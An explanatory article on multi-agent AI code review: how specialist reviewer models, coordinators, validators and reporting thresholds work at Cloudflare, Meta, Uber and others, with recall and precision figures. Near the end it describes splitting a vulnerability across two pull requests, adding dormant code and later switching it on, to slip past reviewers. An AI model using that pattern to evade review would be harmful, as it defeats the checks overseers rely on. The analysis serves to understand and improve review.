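# Multi-agent AI code review before human sign-off: how the pipelines work and where they fail

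## Code review and the arrival of AI reviewers

Code review is the examination of a code change by someone other than its author, usually before the change is merged into the shared code. For most of its history, the reviewer was another programmer. Many software teams now have language models review the change first. Several AI reviewers read it, each looking for one kind of problem, and another model sorts their findings. The author, often also an AI system, then revises the code, and a person gives the final approval.

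### From edit to merge

A team keeps its program in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every past change. To change something, a developer first makes a branch, a separate line of work where edits do not affect the main version, and saves edits there as commits. The developer then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. GitLab, a competing service, calls this a merge request.

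Reviewers usually read the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, rather than the whole program. Suppose an online shop that delivers free on orders over 50 euros lowers the limit to 40. The diff might be one removed line containing 50 and one added line containing 40. Automated checks run on the same change. A build checks whether the program still compiles, tests run it on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and often a scan checks for known security weaknesses. GitHub shows scanning alerts and other automated review results in a separate Findings tab, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. In the shop example, a test that places an order for 45 euros will confirm that delivery is now free. It won't detect that the confirmation email still promises free delivery "over 50 euros" unless somebody thought to test the email too, though a colleague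 who knows the shop might remember it.

The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves and the author can merge the change. Google, whose engineers have written a book describing its practice, requires review for almost every change and asks for three kinds of approval. Another engineer checks that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks that it follows good style. One person usually gives all three approvals, but Google keeps the roles separate because, at its size, it is easier to find a colleague who can check the logic and an owner who can judge the fit than one person free to do everything.

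### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal review began as a way to find errors. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure that IBM had applied to its own software. A team of four (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) went through an overview, individual preparation, an inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. At the meeting, one participant, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others asked questions. The team recorded errors and graded them as major or minor but did not look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. Meetings stopped at two hours because error detection declined after that. If the rework changed more than five percent of the material, the team reinspected all of it.

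An inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours from start to finish. For one business program written at the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections caught 82 percent of all the errors found by the end of its first six months of use.

Later research weakened the case for inspection meetings. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Lawrence Votta found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, and a later comparison found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache, whose contributors lived too far apart to meet, reviewed changes by email. Google introduced a web-based review tool in 2006, and GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request the common form of review. Reviews now generally finished within hours or a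 day. In an experiment in the 1990s, John Knight and Ann Myers had kept the formal inspection but split it into phases, each checking a single quality of the code. Today's specialist AI reviewers divide the work in much the same way.

As review grew lighter, its benefits to teams changed, or at least researchers began to notice more of them. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but only a small proportion of comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor errors in low-level logic. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept colleagues aware of each other's work and produced better solutions. Google's engineers similarly care more about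 whether others will understand the code in years to come than about whether it works today, and they value the written record that each review leaves. Approval also provides accountability, because a second person has consented to the change and can answer for that consent.

An AI reviewer can do only some of these jobs. It can look for defects and comment on clarity and style. But if no colleague reads the change, none of them learns that part of the program, and a language model cannot be held accountable for an outage.

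### Why teams added AI reviewers

The software engineer Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that human review kept pace with programming for decades by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision, now produce a thousand lines in moments, while people read no faster than before.

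The most detailed record of what happens next comes from one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, obtained the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, running from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The main changes over the period were these:

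| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Reviewers handled the increase mostly by approving without comment. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests as before. The share of all pull requests approved silently stayed at about half, so nearly all of the lost human coverage was in reviews with comments.

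The remaining careful review did not speed up either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays later fell, but only because it sent a smaller share of its changes through this slower review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are crude. A growing volume of changes dilutes the revert share, and neither measure captures outages, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to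 maintain. The flat revert rate also cannot be attributed to the AI reviewers, because AI writing and AI reviewing spread through the company over the same months and nobody ran one without the other. The firm was also an unusually favourable site, with no cap on spending for AI tools and many new repositories.

Faros AI, which sells to software teams, reports much worse figures. It followed 22,000 developers and found that as teams moved from low to high AI adoption, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani, who cites these numbers, warns that the company has a commercial interest in how people read them. They do not strictly contradict the revert data. Incidents could rise while reverts stay flat, because a team can fix an incident with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

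Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports the results of a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed every part. Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and so had a stake in that finding. Two-thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown larger. Thirty-eight percent said review had slowed since they adopted AI tools, while 25 percent said it had sped up. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents had written.

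In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. This may describe much the same behaviour as the single company's telemetry, though it sounds more reassuring. A silent approval counts as a manual review, and 58 percent of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail. Another 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for code that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. The person who requested the change was named by 48 percent, and the person who approved it by 14 percent.

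AI review has become routine. GitHub's Copilot reviewer had completed more than 60 million reviews by June 2026, ten times its total less than a year earlier, according to GitHub figures cited by Osmani. Agents now take part in over a fifth of all reviews on GitHub.

### The pipeline and its two basic measures

The simplest form of AI review uses a single model with a general instruction to find bugs. Multi-agent review divides the work among several models. When someone opens a pull request, the system passes the diff to specialist reviewers, language models that are each instructed or trained to look for one kind of problem, such as security or code quality. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that runs up to seven. The specialists can search the surrounding code. Each problem they report is called a finding and usually includes a location, a reason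 and a severity. A coordinator model merges duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the code, ranks the rest and proposes a decision. People see only the findings that reach a minimum score, called the reporting threshold. A rule called the merge gate then approves the change, blocks it, or escalates it to stronger reviewers or a person. If the change is blocked, the author revises it and the reviewers read it again; one review pass followed by one revision is a review round. The final step is sign-off, when an accountable person approves the change for merging, though engineers disagree about whether every change still needs it.

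Two numbers describe how well the reviewing part works. Recall is the share of the real defects that the review finds. Precision is the share of the reported findings that are real problems. Take a change that contains 10 real defects, and a pipeline that reports 8 findings. Six of them point to real defects, a different one each time, and the other two are false alarms, reports of a problem where there is none. Then

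recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

Raising precision tends to lower recall, and vice versa. If the team raises the reporting threshold so that only the five highest-confidence findings are reported, and all five are real, precision rises to 100 percent and recall falls to 50 percent. Developers will probably prefer the stricter setting because it no longer wastes their time on false findings, even though it misses one more defect.

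Precision is also much easier to observe than recall. A developer can check each of the eight findings and discover which two are wrong. Measuring recall requires a count of all the defects, including those nobody has found. The 82 percent in Fagan's example is a recall figure, but it is a percentage of only the errors found by the end of six months, so the true value may have been lower. In the small example, an author who repairs all six reported defects and sends the change back may well get a clean second review. The person signing off then sees no open findings, although four defects remain in the change.

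## How the work is divided among specialist reviewers

In April 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described a system that divides code review among up to seven AI reviewers. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, release management, compliance with the company's engineering standards, and the upkeep of AGENTS.md, a file in each repository that holds instructions for AI agents. Before building this system, Cloudflare tried several existing AI review tools. Many worked well, but they were not flexible enough for a company of its size. Its engineers then gave one model a diff and a rough instruction to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

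### One change at Cloudflare

Suppose a Cloudflare engineer adds a page where customers can download an invoice by entering its number, changing 180 lines in six files. When the engineer opens the merge request, a filter first removes files that people rarely write by hand, such as lock files (lists of the exact library versions a program uses), compressed scripts and most generated code. It keeps database migrations, which change a database's structure, even if a tool generated them.

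The system saves the remaining diff in pieces, one per changed file, and writes the merge request's description and other context to a shared file. The coordinator then starts the specialists in parallel, each with its own session, its own instructions and a set of rules common to all. Each specialist reads the shared context and the pieces of the diff relevant to its job, and it can open other source files or search the codebase. Most specialists have five minutes to finish, but the code quality reviewer has ten because it reads more files.

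On the invoice page, the security reviewer might flag that the code never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The performance reviewer might flag a separate database query for every line of the invoice, and the documentation reviewer might flag a manual that doesn't mention the new page. The compliance reviewer checks the change against the Cloudflare Codex, the company's engineering standards (unrelated to OpenAI's Codex models). One of these standards requires teams to document their APIs' requests and responses in a standard format. The AGENTS.md reviewer would probably report nothing, since a feature built on existing patterns needs no new instructions, but it would report a problem if the team had switched to a different testing tool. The release reviewer runs only when the diff contains release-related files. The code quality reviewer seems to handle ordinary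 logic errors, since no other specialist is assigned to them.

Cloudflare has published the core of the security reviewer's instructions. The reviewer should flag injection flaws (which let an attacker's input run as a command), ways around login or permission checks in the changed code, passwords and keys written into the program, weak cryptography, and missing checks on untrusted input. It should not flag theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions or problems in unchanged code that the merge request does not affect. Nor should it suggest extra defences where the main one is adequate, or a different library. Cloudflare's engineers consider the exclusions more valuable than the list of what to flag. Without them, they write, developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to ignore them all.

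Applying the exclusions takes judgement, though. The missing ownership check may look like a theoretical risk if invoice numbers are long and random, because a thief would have to guess one, but if they are sequential, any customer can read everyone else's invoices. The reviewer has to find out how the numbers are assigned, and the answer may well be in a file that the engineer did not change.

Each specialist returns its findings in a fixed format so that software can sort and count them. Findings have three severity levels: critical for a problem that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, warning for a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and suggestion for an improvement worth considering. A companion post, Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, lists four levels, so the scale may still have been changing.

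Dividing the work also lets Cloudflare use cheaper models for lighter jobs. By default, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex review code quality, security and performance, while Kimi K2.5, which Cloudflare runs on its own platform, handles documentation, releases and AGENTS.md. Cloudflare reserves its most capable models for the coordinator, which merges and filters the findings, and these models account for about 52 percent of the cost. If the security reviewer misses a flaw, the strongest model never receives it as a finding. In the companion post, however, top models handle security-sensitive reviews, and Cloudflare does not explain the discrepancy.

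### The first month's figures

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. It averaged 2.7 reviews per merge request because it reviews a change again when the author pushes a revision. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. The mean cost was $1.19 per review, or about $156,000 for the month and $3.25 per merge request. About 60 percent of the reviews used the full set of specialists, at an average cost of $1.68, while smaller changes get fewer reviewers.

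Cloudflare names Claude Opus 4.7 among the coordinator's models, but that model came out on 16 April, according to *Claude Opus 4.7*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database. The month's figures must therefore come from a slightly older set-up.

The product described in Anthropic's *Code Review* also assigns each agent a different class of problem. Its reviews take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25. It concentrates on bugs that would break a running service and by default ignores formatting and missing tests. The difference in price suggests very different amounts of work per change, but neither company has published figures showing how many additional defects the more expensive review finds.

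Cloudflare breaks down its findings by reviewer. The last column and the bottom row of this table are calculated from its numbers:

| Reviewer | Critical | Warning | Suggestion | Total | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 11,985 | 4.0% |
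| Codex compliance | 224 | 4,411 | 5,019 | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | 18 | 2,675 | 4,185 | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Release | 19 | 321 | 405 | 745 | 2.6% |
| Sum of rows | 7,425 | 57,536 | 80,246 | 145,207 | 5.1% |

Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings in total, 13,896 more than the sum of the rows. The difference may come from the generalist that reviews very small changes, which has no row, but Cloudflare does not explain it.

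Cloudflare also writes that the security reviewer flags the highest proportion of critical issues, at 4 percent, but in its own table the code quality reviewer's proportion is more than twice as high. The code quality reviewer also produced 87 percent of all critical findings. Security ranks first on the combined share of critical findings and warnings, with 51.5 percent against 48.6 percent for code quality. Cloudflare also describes the performance reviewer's findings as more severe than average, but performance ranks last on that combined measure.

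The high figure for code quality may follow from the definition of critical, which includes any bug that will cause an outage, because the code quality reviewer handles ordinary bugs. This reviewer may also rate bugs as more severe than they are. We can't tell from the table whether it does, because Cloudflare has not published how many of the critical findings its engineers confirmed. Some findings may also be counted more than once, since a repeat review has to list every earlier finding that the code's author has not yet fixed.

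Cloudflare is pleased with the average of 1.2 findings per review, which it kept low on purpose. But a low average could mean that the code was good, that the exclusions removed a lot of noise, or that the reviewers missed a lot. Only recall would show whether the reviewers missed a lot, and Cloudflare doesn't report it. It calls the system's accuracy impressive but gives no figure for precision either.

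Later in 2026, Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* reported that the compliance reviewer had found close to 230,000 departures from the Codex over about four months, a monthly rate around six times that in the table. Almost 16,000 of them led the system to withhold approval. By then the Codex had grown to more than 60 documents. The reviewer works from a list of short rules that another agent extracts from these documents, and opens a full document only when it needs more context. It can compare code with a written rule, whereas the security reviewer has no such list for a flaw that nobody at the company has seen before.

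### Specialists made by training

Cloudflare's specialists differ mainly in their instructions. The same model can serve as the security reviewer in one session and the performance reviewer in another, and engineers can change what a reviewer checks by editing a text file. Detailed instructions seem to help. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a system with a separate prompt for each type of security problem. Replacing those prompts with a single question about whether any security issue existed lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64 to 47 percent. This supports asking specific questions, though a team could put all of them to one agent, as in the merged prompts of *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026).

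Developers can also make a specialist by training, which changes the model itself. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Meta's issue collector, a specialist in maintainability, reads a diff and lists problems, and a second model, the validator, filters the list. The collector started as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Its instructions include twelve labels for common problems, such as duplicated logic, unclear names, overlong functions and files left open, and allow it to create other labels. Meta also trained the collector in four steps.

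The team began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They took changes from the previous two years that Meta's engineers had reviewed and kept those that dealt with code quality and had more than one review comment. They excluded changes written by bots or made only for testing, which left about 6,000. Many of the human comments were poor examples, so another Llama model graded them, discarded nitpicks, vague advice and remarks that depended on outside links, and rewrote the rest as explanations of a specific problem. This produced about 5,000 changes, each with a rewritten review for the collector to imitate.

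Next, the team needed a way to score the collector's output. They gave the partly trained collector to a group of developers, who rated its findings on about 1,500 changes with a thumbs up or down and wrote down why. Developers were more willing to criticise one finding than to compare two whole reviews. After a second round of automatic filtering and rewriting, the team used these criticisms to train a judge, another copy of Llama that scores a finding from 0 to 10. On 200 test reviews, half liked by developers and half disliked, the judge was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the untrained Llama and 50 percent for guessing.

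In the third step, the collector wrote ten different reviews of each change, and the judge scored every finding in them. When two reviews of the same change contained findings with the same label but clearly different scores, the team combined those findings into a preference pair and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. For example, a report of two identical blocks of code might be preferred to a complaint about a single repeated line. This step produced 8,400 pairs.

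The last step, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the collector to make the winners more probable and the losers less so. For a change *x*, a winning finding *w* and a losing finding *l*, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(w|x) / p₀(w|x) ) − log( p(l|x) / p₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the collector gives to a finding, and *p₀* is the probability given by a frozen copy of the collector from before this step. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the collector to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket rises to 1.386 and the loss drops to 0.626.

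Every pair comes from findings that the collector has already produced, so if none of the ten reviews mentions a defect, this step cannot directly teach the collector to find it. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit, because its examples contain only what Meta's engineers noticed and wrote down.

The measured gains were small:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 11.3% | 8.1% |
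| After supervised fine-tuning only | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| After preference training only | 14.6% | 7.8% |
| After both | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no special training | 30.4% | 30.6% |

The improvement in recall from 8.1 to 9.3 percent amounts to about two more issues across the benchmark. The trained specialist compares poorly with Claude, a general model from early 2025, but the comparison is unfair because Claude and two other commercial models proposed the issues in the benchmark, and engineers only confirmed or rejected them. Recall here means the share of those models' confirmed findings that the collector also found, a bias that Wong and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their own model because the licences of closed models did not allow the team to use them as judges in training, and because an open model let Meta control its costs and adapt the system to its own code.

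A team with access to a strong general model will probably do better starting with instructions, which are easy to change when developers complain. Training makes more sense for preferences that are hard to write down, such as which duplicated lines are worth mentioning. It also needs thousands of past reviews, and few teams have that many covering security flaws. Meta's team had not yet extended the method to security or performance when it published.

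### Coverage and redundancy

If only one of seven agents looks for security flaws, a change that passes all seven has had one security review. The other six extend the pipeline's coverage to other kinds of problem, but they don't add redundancy, which is a second chance to catch a problem that one reviewer missed. Cloudflare's coordinator has a rule for issues that both the security and the code quality reviewer report, so the code quality reviewer must sometimes come across security flaws. But it has no instructions to search for them, so a team can't count on it to find them.

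A single security reviewer can miss many flaws. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) reports a test of Airbnb's AI security reviewer on 40 vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers had found in production code. The reviewer examined the pull requests that had introduced them, using its production instructions and with no hint that anything was wrong. It found 21 of the 40 with GPT-5.5 as its model, 13 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 with Claude Opus 4.7. One round of automatic improvements to the instructions raised the best result to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. All 40 flaws had escaped whatever checks Airbnb had at the time, so the reviewer might do better on more obvious ones.

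Suppose a team puts six specialists in other subjects beside the reviewer that found 21. Unless one of them strays outside its remit, the total stays at 21. If the team instead adds the reviewer that found 13, the result depends on the overlap. The pair would find 21 if the stronger reviewer had already caught all 13, and 34 if the two had no catches in common. If their successes were statistically independent, the expected total would be

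21 + 13 − (21 × 13 / 40) ≈ 27

Real reviewers tend to struggle with the same difficult cases, which would push the number down.

Narrow instructions can also make a specialist less thorough in its own subject. Under Airbnb's instructions, which are much like Cloudflare's, the reviewer should report only flaws that the change introduces, skip a list of excluded categories, leave out anything it is less than 70 percent confident about, and miss a theoretical issue rather than create noise. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet reported no security problems at all in about three-quarters of the cases they missed, and Opus reported none in 90 percent of its misses. Opus returned an empty list without opening any files on 12 of the 40 pull requests. These were mostly small diffs, such as a changed parameter or a configuration edit, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that permission flaws often enter a codebase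 through such changes.

They think the strict instructions are the most plausible reason for the silence. When they gave the same models broader instructions and asked them to audit existing code for 49 known vulnerabilities, the models made about twice as many file reads and searches. Sonnet found 71 percent of the vulnerabilities and Opus found 37 percent. But the audit prompt also included worked examples of vulnerabilities and a list of files to examine, so it isn't clear how much recall Airbnb would gain by relaxing the exclusions alone. The experiments also didn't measure precision, so they don't show how many false alarms that change would cause.

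Instructions do not explain every miss. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 had the same security instructions and noticed the same odd piece of code. Sonnet only described it as an unconventional approach, as a code quality reviewer might, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation without logging in.

### Defects that fall between remits

Some defects are hard to assign to any specialist because no single part of the change looks wrong. Cloudflare lists several among its system's limitations. The reviewers can detect a changed interface but can't verify that every program relying on it has changed too. They can't determine why a system is designed the way it is, or whether a change moves the architecture in the right direction. They also have difficulty detecting bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

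Cloudflare's worst outage in six years shows how such a defect can develop. It happened in November 2025, before the period covered by the AI reviewers' published figures, so it isn't evidence of how they perform. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced it in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* to a change in database permissions that let users see information about more tables. An existing query elsewhere worked correctly only when one set of tables was visible, so it began returning duplicate rows. These went into a file that the company's bot detection software uses on every server. The file normally held about 60 entries, and the software had room for 200. When the duplicates pushed the file past that limit, the software crashed, and much of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about three hours.

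A security reviewer could reasonably have approved the permission change, which was part of an effort to make database access safer. A performance reviewer could have approved the limit of 200, which saved memory and left plenty of room. The query was old code and would not have appeared in the diff. Someone had to connect all three to foresee the outage, and none of the seven reviewers is assigned that task.

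Cloudflare turned the lessons into Codex rules that the compliance reviewer can check. One bans .unwrap(), the instruction that stopped the program when it met an error, outside tests and build scripts. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. Cloudflare says that such rules would have led to the rejection of the merge requests behind the November outage and another in December. That is plausible for the crash, but banning one instruction doesn't determine what the program should do instead. An older version of the same software did not crash that day but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away real visitors. The rules let a specialist recognise one cause of the outage from the diff alone, but the diff still doesn't show the connection between the database and the file.

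More context helps somewhat. Cloudflare's AGENTS.md files can name the services a repository depends on and those that depend on it, so a reviewer knows which other services a change might affect. For architecture, the company added an agent that reads design documents, which give it much more information than an eighth specialist would get from the same diff. Reimann reports that the agent has assessed almost 600 designs since May 2026, many of them presumably before anyone had written the code.

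A defect can also be spread across pull requests. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri give the example of one change that adds vulnerable code behind a switch that is off, and a later change that turns the switch on. Attackers cannot reach the code until the second change, which may be a single harmless-looking line. A reviewer told to ignore unchanged code has little reason to check what that line turns on. The researchers left such cases out of their 40 because they could not attribute them to one pull request, so Airbnb's recall figures do not cover them.

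## How findings are merged, checked and filtered

Suppose Cloudflare's security and code quality reviewers both report that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice. The security reviewer adds that it couldn't determine how the company assigns invoice numbers. The engineer should get one finding, or perhaps none if the numbers are too random to guess. Companies merge and filter such findings in quite different ways.

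### Three designs

Cloudflare's coordinator does all the merging, checking and filtering after the specialists finish, in what the company calls a judge pass. It keeps one copy of each duplicated finding, in the section of the review where it fits best, and moves misfiled findings, such as a performance problem that the code quality reviewer noticed. Then it drops speculative findings, nitpicks, false alarms and anything the project's conventions contradict. When it is unsure, it can check the source code. The engineer receives the results in a single comment.

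This design has no numerical score. The reporting threshold depends on how the coordinator interprets its instructions, so a team can't raise it by a known amount, and the same borderline finding might be reported in one run and dropped in the next. However, the coordinator sees everything at once, so it could connect the security reviewer's doubt about invoice numbers with a file that another specialist mentioned.

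In Anthropic's Code Review, agents propose findings and a verification step checks each one against how the code behaves. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. An engineer can expand a finding to see how the system verified it. Teams can require more evidence in a file called REVIEW.md. One suggested rule requires any claim about behaviour to cite a file and line, because a function's name may not match what it does. Under that rule, the invoice finding would have to cite the file and line where the program generates invoice numbers.

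The two companies also treat old bugs differently. Cloudflare's security reviewer skips old bugs that the merge request doesn't affect, while Anthropic's service labels them "pre-existing" and reports them separately. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one such bug that turned up during a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. A type mismatch in neighbouring code was silently erasing the cache of encryption keys at every sync. According to the same post, engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the product's findings as incorrect, but that figure can't include real defects that the verification step discarded.

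Meta's validator is the only one of the three with published precision and recall. Wong and colleagues reuse the judge from the collector's training to score each finding from 0 to 10. For some types of problem, the judge's instructions include specific guidelines. A finding must reach a minimum score and also pass hand-written rules, which differ by type of problem and programming language because the collector's accuracy varied with both. The team tested this set-up against one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both the collecting and the judging, followed by the same kind of rules. The counts in this table are approximate and calculated from the published percentages:

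| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Findings | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's collector alone | 13.5% | 9.3% | 131 | 18 | 113 |
| Meta's collector and validator | 78.2% | 1.2% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude alone | 30.4% | 30.6% | 193 | 59 | 134 |
| Claude collecting and judging | 51.6% | 11.5% | 43 | 22 | 21 |

Meta's filter removed more than 99 percent of the false alarms, but also about 87 percent of the real findings. Across roughly 80 code changes, it let through about two of the benchmark's roughly 190 real problems. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the score and the rules. Given the judge's 62 percent accuracy, either the rules did much of the filtering or the minimum score was very high.

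Wong and colleagues conclude that their trained judge separates valid from invalid findings better than Claude does, and its precision is higher. But the Claude set-up delivered 22 real problems and 21 false alarms, or one false alarm for every four changes, while the trained judge's set-up delivered two real problems and one false alarm. Even allowing for Claude's part in writing the benchmark, many teams would surely prefer the Claude set-up's results.

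### How other companies score findings

Uber's system, uReview, works more like Meta's. *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a second prompt that gives every comment a confidence score. The minimum score a comment needs depends on which specialist wrote it, the programming language and the category of problem. Uber adjusts these minimums using developers' feedback, but the paper does not list them. A filter then merges comments with similar meanings, and a classifier suppresses categories that developers have tended to dislike, such as readability and minor logging changes. In Uber's tests, the best combination used Claude 4 Sonnet to write comments and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to grade them.

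By 2026, uReview took comments from several generators tuned for different levels of cost and performance. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), these generators repeat one another's findings and produce too many comments, so merging matters more as a team adds reviewers. But a filter that compares meanings may merge separate problems. If one comment reports a missing ownership check on the invoice page and another reports the same omission on the receipts page, the filter may treat them as duplicates, and the engineer will fix only one page.

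Atlassian trained a classifier on more than 53,000 review comments from its own repositories to predict the probability that a developer will change the code in response to a new comment. It hides comments that score below a minimum, which it chose by A/B testing. Predicting whether developers will act on a comment is easier than predicting whether the comment is correct, because past records show whether they changed the code. But a correct warning that developers habitually ignore will get a low score. If they ignore warnings about rare security problems because the explanations are hard to follow, the classifier will learn to hide those warnings.

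### Checking a finding by running the code

A second model that only reads a finding may accept it for the same reasons the first did. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports an extreme case. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that part of the encryption library OpenSSL contained a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by observing how a program responds to altered ones. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Agreement between the security and code quality reviewers about the invoice page is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if both run on the same model. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice would be much more convincing.

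Some filters run such tests automatically. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines models that judge whether a program meets a written requirement. These models often reject correct programs. When a model rejects a program and suggests a fix, the paper's filter runs the original and the fixed version on the same tests. If both pass and produce the same outputs, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fixed version fails. If both fail, the tests may be stricter than the requirement, or the fix may be wrong too.

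A replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), found that with hidden tests this filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, a useful reduction that still left about two-thirds of them.

The method can also reject a correct finding if the tests don't cover the problem. In the online shop's free-delivery change, a reviewer might notice the outdated confirmation email and suggest new wording. If the tests check only delivery charges, the original and corrected versions will both pass with identical outputs, and the filter will reject the finding because the new wording appears unnecessary.

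Review agents seldom run code unless a system makes them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that ten models reviewing changes used about 8 percent of their turns to run code and 75 percent to read and search. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it had only the diff. A stricter threshold for reporting findings can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch more problems because it only discards findings.

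### Where to set the threshold

After these checks, some findings will still be uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is real, B the amount saved by catching a defect, and C the cost of a false alarm. The expected gain from reporting the finding is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that catching a defect now saves an hour of later work, and a false alarm wastes 15 minutes. The threshold is then 15 / 75, or 0.2, so the team should report any finding with more than a 20% chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong.

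Actual thresholds can be much higher. Anthropic offers a review plugin for its coding tool Claude Code, separate from the managed Code Review service, in which five reviewers propose findings and each finding gets a confidence score from 0 to 100. By default the plugin posts only those that score at least 80, though users can change this. A score of 80 is equivalent to *p* = 0.8 only if about 80 percent of the findings with that score turn out to be real, which a team would have to check on its own code. If it is equivalent, then

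0.8 = C / (B + C), so C = 4B

A false alarm would have to waste four times as much time as a caught defect saves. If catching a defect saves an hour, each false alarm would have to waste four hours, far longer than anyone needs to read and dismiss a mistaken comment.

Trębacz and colleagues use a slightly fuller formula, which subtracts the cost of checking a finding whether or not it turns out to be real. Calling that cost V, and letting C stand for only the additional damage from a false alarm, the threshold becomes

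p > (C + V) / (B + C)

If 10 of the 15 minutes in the example are checking time, this gives 15 / 65, or about 0.23. The extra term barely changes the answer, so a threshold of 0.8 needs a justification other than the minutes each false alarm wastes.

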